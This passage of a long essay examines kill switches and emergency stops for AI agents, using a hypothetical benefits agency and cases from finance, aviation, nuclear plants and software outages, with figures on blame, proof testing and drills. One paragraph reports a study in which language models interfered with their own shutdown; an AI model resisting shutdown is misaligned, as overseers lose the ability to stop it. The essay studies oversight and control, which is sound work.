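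Competition makes a stop more expensive for a developer, which loses customers to its rivals if it pauses alone. The stop also averts less harm if those rivals go on to release equally dangerous systems. The regulator deciding whether to halt a widely used model had a threshold of 5%, assuming a stop would avert half of the harm. If rivals would cause most of that harm anyway and the stop averts only a twentieth of it, the threshold rises to 50%, even before counting the lost customers.

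Then there is the problem of blame. Suppose that the agency's manager would suffer 10 units of blame for a needless stop and 40 for failing to order a necessary one. If she stops the agent in time, the harm never happens and her colleagues see only the backlog, so they may blame her for a needless stop even when the danger was real. She then expects 10 units of blame if she stops the agent and 40*p* if she doesn't, where *p* is the probability of danger. Stopping is better for her only if

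*p* > 10 / 40 = 25%

which is five times the agency's own threshold of 5%. If she can share the blame for a missed stop equally with three other people, her part of it falls to 10. She then has no personal reason to stop the agent even if she is certain of the danger.

These figures are invented, and many people would act out of concern for the claimants even if it hurt their careers. But an organisation that relies on that concern is asking its managers to act against their own interests each time they use the switch.

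### Schelling on commitment

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied threats like these in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat, in his sense, is a promise to do something that the person making it would rather not do when the time comes. Opponents who understand this won't believe the threat. Schelling's solution is for the person to change their incentives in advance by giving up the freedom to back down.

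Suppose a developer promises to pause if a test finds a dangerous capability. If a test finds one, pausing would cost the developer $300 million, while continuing would cost $100 million in expected fines and lawsuits. The developer will continue, and anyone who knows these figures can predict this. Now suppose it has deposited $250 million with an independent trustee and will lose the money if it continues. Continuing would then cost $350 million, so keeping the promise is cheaper.

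A deposit is one way to do this. Schelling also discusses staking one's reputation, signing contracts with penalties and handing the decision to someone whose incentives differ from one's own. He also suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first makes the rest believable. For example, the agency could suspend its agent's power to refuse housing claims for a day after a minor fault. The agency would lose little, and the supplier would learn that it is willing to act.

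The June order seems to have had this kind of effect on other developers. One person familiar with it told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, but said publicly that such requests should not become the norm. Perez notes that this delay rested on voluntary agreements, so the government did not have to order it.

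Commitment also prevents people from backing down when they turn out to be wrong. The developer would lose its $250 million deposit for continuing even if the test had been faulty. It could let an independent panel return the deposit in that case, but then the promise would be only as reliable as the panel.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known attempt by an AI company to commit itself in advance. The company pledged to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

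The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar limits, but they had not done so to the extent it wanted. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Critics saw this as proof that voluntary promises fail once they become expensive to keep. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the change understandable but worried about the loss of fixed thresholds. He told Time magazine that without them, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

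Anthropic's argument is serious, since a lone pause averts less harm when rivals continue. But the company knew about its rivals in 2023, and a pledge that lapses when competition becomes intense is of little use, because that is when people most need it. In Schelling's terms, the pledge was weak from the start, because Anthropic had staked its reputation but no money, no outsider could hold it to the promise, and it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked.

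Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The title was premature, because the companies did pause later that year. But they chose those pauses at the time and decided for themselves when most of them would end, so rivals and regulators could not have counted on them beforehand.

A promise to pause if others also pause would be easier to keep, because nobody who kept it would fall behind. In July, as Perez recounts, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable, and independent evaluators who would work inside the companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Their endorsement does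 not commit the companies to it, however, and each company would need to verify that the others had stopped. The evaluators might make that possible if all the companies admit them and let them report what they find.

### Making a stop easier to order

The most straightforward remedy is a less disruptive stop. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality in June, American customers could have continued working. It might also have offered to send all requests involving software security to an older model while it investigated, although officials might not have accepted this. Companies have to build such options beforehand because they can't design them in 90 minutes. However, a manager who has a mild option may keep using it after the evidence justifies a full stop.

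Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the system. At the benefits agency, that could be an official outside the unit that runs the agent, whose budget doesn't depend on how many claims it processes. But the June case suggests that someone who loses nothing when a system stops may stop it on weak evidence. It would help if the official had to publish the reasons for each stop, and later an assessment of whether it was needed. The agency could apply the same rule to warnings she decided not to act on, so that she has to answer for both kinds of error.

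Published criteria make it harder to ignore a warning or to invent one. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to score any method of bypassing a model's safeguards:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

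By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same thing. With agreed criteria, officials and the company could at least have argued about the scores rather than about whether the other side was serious. But the companies drafting the criteria sell AI models or invest in companies that do, and they might set the threshold for a stop too high. The draft also covers only deliberate misuse, so it would not help with an agent that misreads a housing rule.

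Organisations can also protect people who order a stop in good faith. If the agency reduced the blame for a needless stop from 10 units to 1, a manager who shares the blame for missed stops would order a stop when the danger was more than 10% likely. At half a unit, her threshold would match the agency's 5%. With no blame at all, she might stop the agent at the slightest suspicion, so the agency should still ask her to record her reasons. Suppliers need protection too. The contract terms quoted on Mondaq cover a stop that the law requires, but a company that stops a model on its own suspicion would want assurance that customers could not sue it.

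Protecting people from blame may not be enough to make them use the switch. Many airlines promise not to blame pilots who abandon a landing and go round again. But the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that crews did so in only about 3% of the unstable approaches for which company policy required it. Most of the other approaches ended in safe landings, so pilots probably learned that they could ignore the rule.

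### Automatic triggers and China's circuit breaker

An automatic trigger avoids hesitation, because nobody has to decide at the time. Stock exchanges have used such triggers since the crash of October 1987. These *circuit breakers* suspend trading when prices move by more than a set amount, to give investors time to think.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5% from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, trading would end for the day. The index fell by 5% that afternoon and reached 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell by 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and after the pause, trading ended for the day almost as soon as it resumed. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the mechanism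 that evening, after four trading days.

The dispute is about whether the circuit breaker hastened the selling it was meant to calm. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. When prices approach the limit, investors who fear being unable to sell later rush to sell now, which pushes prices to the limit. The commission partly agreed, saying that the mechanism had made the fall worse but had not been its main cause. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can lower prices and make them more volatile, which raises the chance of a halt.

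On the other hand, investors had good reasons to sell that week. The yuan was falling, figures for Chinese manufacturing were weak, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. The index fell by about 5% again on 11 January, when there was no longer a circuit breaker to hasten selling. Two halts in one turbulent week can't show how far prices would have fallen without the circuit breaker.

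But the design probably made matters worse. The two Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first pause had good reason to fear the second. American exchanges pause trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020 the first limit stopped trading on four days, but the index never reached the second. The American and Chinese markets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

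An AI system could also have a magnet effect if people can see a stop coming and gain by acting first. Customers of a model that is close to its limit might rush their work through, adding to the load when the danger is greatest. Claimants at the benefits agency can't see the refusal rate, so they can't act ahead of a stop. But a manager could still avoid triggering the stop by leaving doubtful claims undecided so that they don't count as refusals. The agency should count delayed claims as well.

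It also has to choose the limit carefully. Suppose the agent normally refuses 20% of its 10,000 daily claims. If the rate varies only by chance, its standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. The misread housing rule raises the rate by two points. A trigger set two points above normal would miss the fault on about half of all days, while one set one point above normal would catch it on the first day more than 99% of the time. The lower trigger would also cause a false stop about once every 160 working days, and more often in practice, because refusals vary for other reasons.

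The same trigger would be useless at the trial stage of 500 claims a day, because the standard deviation would be 1.8 points and the trigger would go off by chance on more than one day in four. Managers would soon ignore it or switch it off. Until the volume grows, the agency would do better to rely on the caseworkers who check a daily sample.

When the trigger goes off, it could hold the agent's refusals until a caseworker has looked at some of them, while approvals continue. A false alarm would then delay about 2,000 refusals by perhaps a day. A duty manager would decide whether to stop anything else.

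## Why do rarely used switches fail, and what does testing achieve?

An automatic trigger can detect a fault in the benefits agent and still achieve nothing if the switch it activates broke months earlier. Faults in the agent show up in complaints and refusal rates, but a fault in the switch has no effect until someone needs the switch, so nobody has a reason to notice it.

Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* gives the example of a shutdown valve in an industrial plant. The valve stays open during normal operation, when instruments can hardly detect whether it would still close. The agency's switch can also fail without anyone noticing. The bank might change its systems so that the agency's command to cancel a key no longer works, or the only person who knows the procedure might leave.

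### How long a failure stays hidden

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a simple approximation for the average probability that a device will fail when someone needs it:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and *T* is the time between proof tests, so about λ*T* failures occur in each interval. A failure can happen at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, until the next test. The device is therefore out of action for a fraction λ*T*/2 of the time.

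Suppose a switch develops one hidden failure every ten years, so that λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the average probability of failure is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. With monthly tests it is 0.4%. If nobody tests the switch for ten years, the probability that it has failed by the end is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. (The approximation holds only when λ*T* is small, so this last figure comes from the exact formula.)

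The approximation also assumes that real emergencies are much rarer than tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that this is because tests should reveal a failure before an emergency reveals it. An agency that expects an emergency every two years gets little protection from testing every three.

A rate of one failure in ten years is probably optimistic for software. The keys, permissions and connections around the switch change all the time, and any change can break it, even though code doesn't wear out like a valve. If changes break the switch once every two years, it will be broken about 21% of the time with yearly tests and 2% with monthly tests. Testing it after every change that might affect it would be better still.

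### Tests that miss part of the switch

A test can miss some faults. Suppose the agency's yearly test cancels the agent's login and checks that the agent can no longer sign in. This would not reveal a second key that still works, or a bank that ignores requests to hold payments. If the test covers 60% of the possible failures, the other 40% build up from year to year. Over ten years, the switch's average failure probability is then about 20%, four times what it would be if the test found every fault.

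| Tests over ten years | Share of failures a test can find | Average probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 100% | 0.4% |
| Yearly | 100% | 5% |
| Yearly | 90% | 9% |
| Monthly | 60% | 18% |
| Yearly | 60% | 20% |
| None | – | 37% |

Testing twelve times as often barely helps if each test misses the same failures. The agency would gain much more by extending its yearly test to cover 90% of failures. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, writes that engineers often misunderstand or overlook test coverage when they calculate how reliable a safety system is.

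To test a plant's shutdown valve fully, operators often have to shut down the plant, which costs money and carries its own risks. Many therefore use a *partial stroke test*, closing the valve by perhaps 15% to see whether it moves. In HSE's illustrative example, a valve that operators test only at a full shutdown every four years has an average failure probability of 3.2%. Adding partial tests every three months reduces this to 1.5%. But even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 1.4%, because some failures, such as a valve that moves but doesn't close completely, show up only in a full test.

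The agency could combine tests in the same way, by cancelling one of the agent's keys every week and running the full shutdown procedure twice a year. It should not use the weekly test as an excuse to postpone the full one. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some companies use partial tests to save money by running full tests less often, which leaves the plant no safer than before.

### Why two switches are not twice as safe

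Adding a second switch can help less than multiplying the failure probabilities would imply, even if the two switches have nothing in common. If each has a 5% chance of failing, multiplying gives a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) that both fail. But if staff test both on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, which raises the true average to λ²*T*²/3, or 0.33%.

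Shared causes, such as a login system that both switches need, matter more. Engineers write β for the share of failures that disable both at once. If β is 10%, shared failures contribute 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%. Adding the separate failures gives about 0.77%, three times the result of multiplying the two switches' failure probabilities. A third switch with the same shared causes would reduce the total only to about 0.52%, and adding more could not bring it below 0.5%.

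The agency can do better without extra tests by testing the two switches six months apart. Either test can reveal a shared fault, so such faults stay hidden for half as long and the average falls to about 0.42%, provided that staff check the other switch whenever they find one broken. Having different people carry out the two tests would also help, because one technician following a wrong procedure can disable both switches.

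A test probably left the backup water supply disabled before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. When the main supply of cooling water to the steam generators failed, the emergency pumps started as intended, but valves on both emergency lines were closed. Workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and had probably forgotten to reopen them. An operator found the closed valves about eight minutes into the accident. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the delay didn't significantly affect the outcome but did add to the confusion.

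### What successful drills prove

Managers may overestimate how much a run of successful drills proves about a switch's reliability. The formula for samples of claims applies to drills too. If a switch fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It therefore takes about 300 drills without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one drill fails, the total needed rises to more than 470.

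Few organisations will ever hold 300 full drills, which would take 25 years at one a month. A year of twelve perfect drills rules out only failure rates above about 22%. Drills are still worth holding, mainly because they find faults that people can fix, and people often learn more from one failure than from a long run of successes.

Software is easier to test repeatedly, since the agency could stop and restart a copy of its agent 300 times in one night. But 300 identical stops would show only that the switch works under one set of conditions. The agency would learn more by varying the conditions, for instance by stopping the agent partway through a payment or while the login system is down.

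The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one drill to the next. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes this as a process whose probability of failure is constant over the product's service life, however often people use it. An AI agent rarely stays the same for that long. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the agency drills weekly, each version gets only 13 drills, and a perfect record rules out only failure rates above about 21%. Drills on earlier versions still provide evidence about any part that hasn't changed. This is another reason to keep the switch separate from the agent. If the switch works by cancelling keys at the bank, past drills of it remain informative after the model changes.

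### A kill switch that caused an outage

An outage on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows how misleading a good record can be. Its engineers were increasing the amount of data their system could inspect, to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in a common programming tool. An internal testing tool, which had no effect on customers, couldn't handle the larger amount, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch built to disable malfunctioning rules quickly.

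Cloudflare (2025) reports that its staff had used this switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never used it on a rule of the "execute" type, which runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly. Later code looked for the rule's results, found none and crashed. Customers who used an older version of the software together with a common set of protective rules received error messages for about 25 minutes. These customers accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled.

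The faulty code had been there for years. The switch's successes on other types of rule were no evidence that it would work on this one. The change also reached every server within seconds, because the system that delivered it didn't introduce changes gradually. A kill switch has to act fast, but that speed also spreads any fault in the switch. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system designed to improve reliability had caused the harm. Cloudflare says in *Code Orange Fail Small complete* that it has since made configuration changes safer and revised its emergency procedures.

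### People who have never used the button

A working switch can go unused because the people nearby don't think of it. In February 2026, none of the riders who passed Steven McCluskey on the escalator in Somerville pressed the stop button. Perez, drawing on local reporting of the surveillance video, writes that most took the staircase alongside, but two people pulled at him briefly before moving on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the transit authority took more than 22 minutes to reach him.

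After his death the authority ran a campaign to remind riders that they could press the button. In June, the neighbouring city's notice *Escalator Safety* (City of Cambridge, 2026) advised riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator. On 31 July the same escalator in Somerville caught another rider's clothing. This time, according to Perez, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes, and the rider survived with a hand injury.

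Two incidents can't show that the campaign worked. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person directly ahead of the second rider pressed the button, so someone was very close when she fell. News coverage of the death may also have taught people about the button, with or without the campaign. Still, it is plausible that people will use a stop more readily once they have been told about it, and reminders cost little.

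Publicizing a switch also invites misuse. In the 1980s Washington's transit authority avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Only staff can reach the benefits agency's switch, so the agency has less to fear from pranks and little reason to keep the procedure in a manual that nobody reads.

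### Trained people who carry on

Airline pilots abandon the landing, or "go around", in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they know exactly how to do it, so ignorance can't explain the low rate. An approach is *unstable* if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it reaches a set height. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable. In 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and pilots would go around in about 12 of those and land in the other 388, against company policy.

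*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports on an online survey of pilots and airline managers about go-around decisions. Pilots underestimated the risk and considered the criteria unrealistic, while managers paid little attention to whether crews complied. An earlier study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway had found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. The report estimates that go-arounds could have prevented 54% of all airline accidents, but this is probably too high, because it seems to apply the 83% to every accident during approach and landing, including those where the aircraft never left the runway.

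Going around is also risky. Pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. If crews obeyed the policy every time, go-arounds would rise from 12 to 400 per 10,000 approaches, and about 40 of those might be hazardous. Part of the danger is that crews get little practice, because go-arounds are rare. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend better training as well as higher compliance, and they propose new criteria that would let crews avoid going around when the risk of landing is very low.

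A manager at the benefits agency may likewise get used to ignoring alarms that have so far proved harmless. It would help if someone reviewed every ignored alarm without punishing her, as Blajev and Curtis suggest for unstable landings.

### Alarms with a familiar explanation

People may also respond promptly to an alarm but get its cause wrong. In 2014, staff at DuPont's La Porte plant blamed their alarms on condensation. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2019 report, workers went to drain the water from the pipes, as they had often done before, and in doing so released toxic liquid methyl mercaptan into the building.

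Their guess was reasonable. In a hypothetical case where water sets off the alarm 50 times a year and the chemical does so once in ten years, only about one alarm in 500 is dangerous. Staff who always blame water would be right the other 499 times, but the one mistake could kill them. More accurate guessing would have helped them little compared with a response that was safe in both cases, such as staying out of the building until someone had tested the air.

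The agency's plan to hold refusals when their rate jumps also lets staff act without first identifying the cause.

### Why people miss rare faults

Monitoring an AI system often means looking for errors that rarely occur. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how rarity affects this kind of search in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool gave up looking sooner.

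Some of these misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Later experiments by Wolfe and others still found the effect in harder, more realistic searches, even when people could correct themselves. They also found it among newly trained airport screeners.

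The percentages may not carry over from finding a hammer in a picture to judging a benefits claim, but a caseworker who scrolls through the agent's decisions looking for mistakes faces a similar risk. If she checks 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and misses 30% of the errors, three people will go without their money. The agency's daily sample largely avoids this problem, because caseworkers decide those claims themselves instead of searching for a rare error.

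Where people do have to search, an organisation can make targets less rare by adding artificial ones. Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. The agency could plant 100 known errors a month among the decisions its reviewers check. If they caught 70, it could estimate that they miss about three in ten errors. It would have to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on them, and reviewers would spend some time checking claims that don't exist.

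### Tests that cause accidents

Every test of a stop mechanism interferes with a working system, and some tests have ended in disaster. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps during a power cut until the diesel generators took over.

The electricity grid needed power that day, so the operators postponed the test by several hours and a different shift carried it out. They let the reactor's power fall far below the planned level and disabled some of the automatic protection to keep the test going. At the end of the test, they pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the reactor as they entered. Power surged, and within seconds the reactor exploded. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group concluded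 in 1992 that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.

Specialists had already seen this effect at another reactor in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know that the button could be dangerous in the state they had put the reactor in. Like Cloudflare's kill switch, the button failed under conditions in which nobody had tried it. The disaster is a reason to test a stop under unusual conditions, preferably on a copy or in a simulation. It also shows why a test plan should specify when to abandon the test, and why the people running it should not be free to disable protection to finish.

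### Surprise drills and deliberate faults

A drill announced in advance tests whether the switch works but not whether anyone would notice an emergency. A surprise drill tests both, but people may mistake it for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. One employee thought the attack was real and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had not prepared one.

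Surprise drills may also teach staff to assume that alarms are not real. If the benefits agency holds a drill every month and a real emergency occurs every five years, 60 of every 61 alarms will be drills. Staff therefore have to respond to every alarm in the same way, up to the point where a supervisor who knows about the drill can intervene. That supervisor should have a message ready to cancel the drill.

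Some software companies go further and deliberately break parts of their own systems, a practice called *fault injection*. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which the company described publicly in 2011, shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. Engineers know that any server may fail, so they build services that can keep working without it. Netflix also practises losing an entire region of Amazon's data centres. It credited this practice with limiting the effects of an Amazon failure in September 2015, though the company was judging its own method.

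Netflix can accept the risk of fault injection because it has spare servers to take over and because a failed test interrupts a film rather than a benefit payment. The benefits agency could start by testing a copy of its system with made-up claims. There it can block the bank connection or have an agent ignore a stop command without affecting anyone. It should move to the live system only once it can limit a test to a few claims and end it quickly.

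Even companies that rehearse failures often can leave some out. On 4 October 2021 Facebook's engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the network between its data centres. A bug in the tool that should have blocked such a command let it through, and it disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's services were down for about six hours. The company said earlier drills had helped it restore them safely, but it had never rehearsed losing the whole network.

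### Small stops, staff rotation and automatic stops

Routine short stops are probably the least disruptive remedy for the agency. If it halts the agent for five minutes each working day, about 104 claims wait five minutes longer. The agency would complete 300 stops in about 14 months, and a fault that these stops can reveal would stay hidden for half a day on average. Managers could take turns, so that none would use the switch for the first time in an emergency.

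Such a short pause would not show whether the agency could manage without the agent for a week, because that requires longer practice in manual work. It also would not reveal faults outside the usual routine, and the agent's behaviour might adapt to a pause that always comes at noon. The agency should vary the time and method, for example by cancelling keys one day and blocking the network the next.

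Staff who monitor the agent also lose concentration. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for up to two hours and reported when it made an unusually long jump. They detected noticeably fewer jumps after the first half hour. Rotating staff between monitoring and other work limits this effect. But each handover can lose information, and more people need training. If twelve managers share twelve full drills a year, for example, each leads only one.

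An automatic stop doesn't depend on a person staying alert. Blajev and Curtis think that automated alerts could be the most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. But an automatic stop's sensor and software can also develop hidden failures, so they need proof tests too. Suppose the automatic stop misses 5% of real faults and a person watching separately misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1.5% of faults. If the person starts relying on the automatic stop and misses 80%, this rises to 4%, only slightly better than the 5% missed by the automatic stop alone.

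The system can instead stop the risky function at once and let a caseworker decide within an hour whether to restart it. She then investigates a specific event rather than watching a screen all day. Frequent false stops make this review less reliable, because a caseworker who has restarted the agent after 50 false stops in a row may approve the next restart without looking.

### Do AI developers test their switches?

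There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI developers rehearse stopping a deployed model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which specifically covers shutdown tests. The institute does say it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. A technical test of the switch would not show who has that authority.

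Perez found that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. He also cites a 2025 review of 30 deployed agents, in which the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Without such a threshold, a company can rehearse how to stop a model but not how to decide when to stop it.

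Companies may well hold drills they don't publish, so this evidence can't show that they never test. OpenAI says its Control Room switch can stop a job within 35 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how often the switch works. To judge a switch, outsiders would need to know how often the company tests it, which parts each test covers, how many tests have failed and what has changed since the last test.

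Researchers have studied the models' behaviour much more than the switches. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to test whether they would interfere with a shutdown. The results can't be reduced to one failure rate for future use, because they depended on how the researchers worded and placed the instructions. Most models interfered more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than in the user's message.

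The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was in effect an unplanned test on real customers. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and a rehearsal with a few test accounts might have revealed this before the government's order did.

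## Can people take over when the AI is off?

After the benefits agency switches off its agent, people have to decide the claims. The agency may have too few caseworkers left, and those who remain may have forgotten how to do the work. Engineers worried about lost skills long before AI agents existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then spends most of the shift watching and gets no practice at controlling the process, so an experienced operator may become inexperienced. By the time the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the work is harder than usual.

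An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target, and it becomes hard to tell whether the plant or the operator is at fault. People who take over suddenly also don't know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this.

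The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors never did, so an organisation may not notice the loss of manual skill for years. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual, even though doing so kept them in practice.

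At the benefits agency, the agent might decide ordinary claims and pass unusual ones to a person. A caseworker hired after the agency began using the agent may never have decided an ordinary claim from start to finish. Without a sense of what is normal, she will find the unusual claims harder too.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, having them practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she would teach general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. Written procedures can't cover everything either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

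### What pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test of her argument because they fly highly automated aircraft but have to be able to fly without the automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, but only two ever practised with all the automatic controls off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

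The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. When they flew an arrival with the automatic controls off, they strayed from 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small group. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

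The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised such faults in their airline's training did no better than the others, possibly because training covers only a few familiar failures.

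About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. This may mean that pilots keep their skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing, but a correlation among 16 people can't establish that. The study also had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

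Even so, the difference between the two kinds of skill matters for office work, which relies almost entirely on the kind that pilots lost. The agency already has caseworkers decide 150 random claims a day to check its agent, and this also gives them practice. If 40 caseworkers take turns, six at a time, each does a full day of ordinary claims about once every seven working days.

### Air France 447

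On 1 June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and its speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. He mostly kept pulling the nose up, although a stall warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

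The case closely resembles Bainbridge's account, because the automation handed over a rare and confusing problem without notice. But forgotten skills explain only part of what happened. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. The warning also misled them. It stopped when the aircraft became so slow that the computers rejected the sensor readings, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar aircraft and kept control.

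Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a comparable failure, in which every speed reading in the cockpit was wrong. The pilots were better at recognising the fault than at handling it. All 16 noticed it and 15 worked out the cause, yet 15 slowed down enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times. Most responded correctly by lowering the nose.

### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

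Evidence about AI itself is newer and comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. They concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

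Critics pointed out that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame. The centres' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. The study also didn't assign patients at random, so those examined without the software in the second period may have differed from those in the first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, adds that seasonal variation could have affected the results because each period lasted only three months. The review found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

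A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

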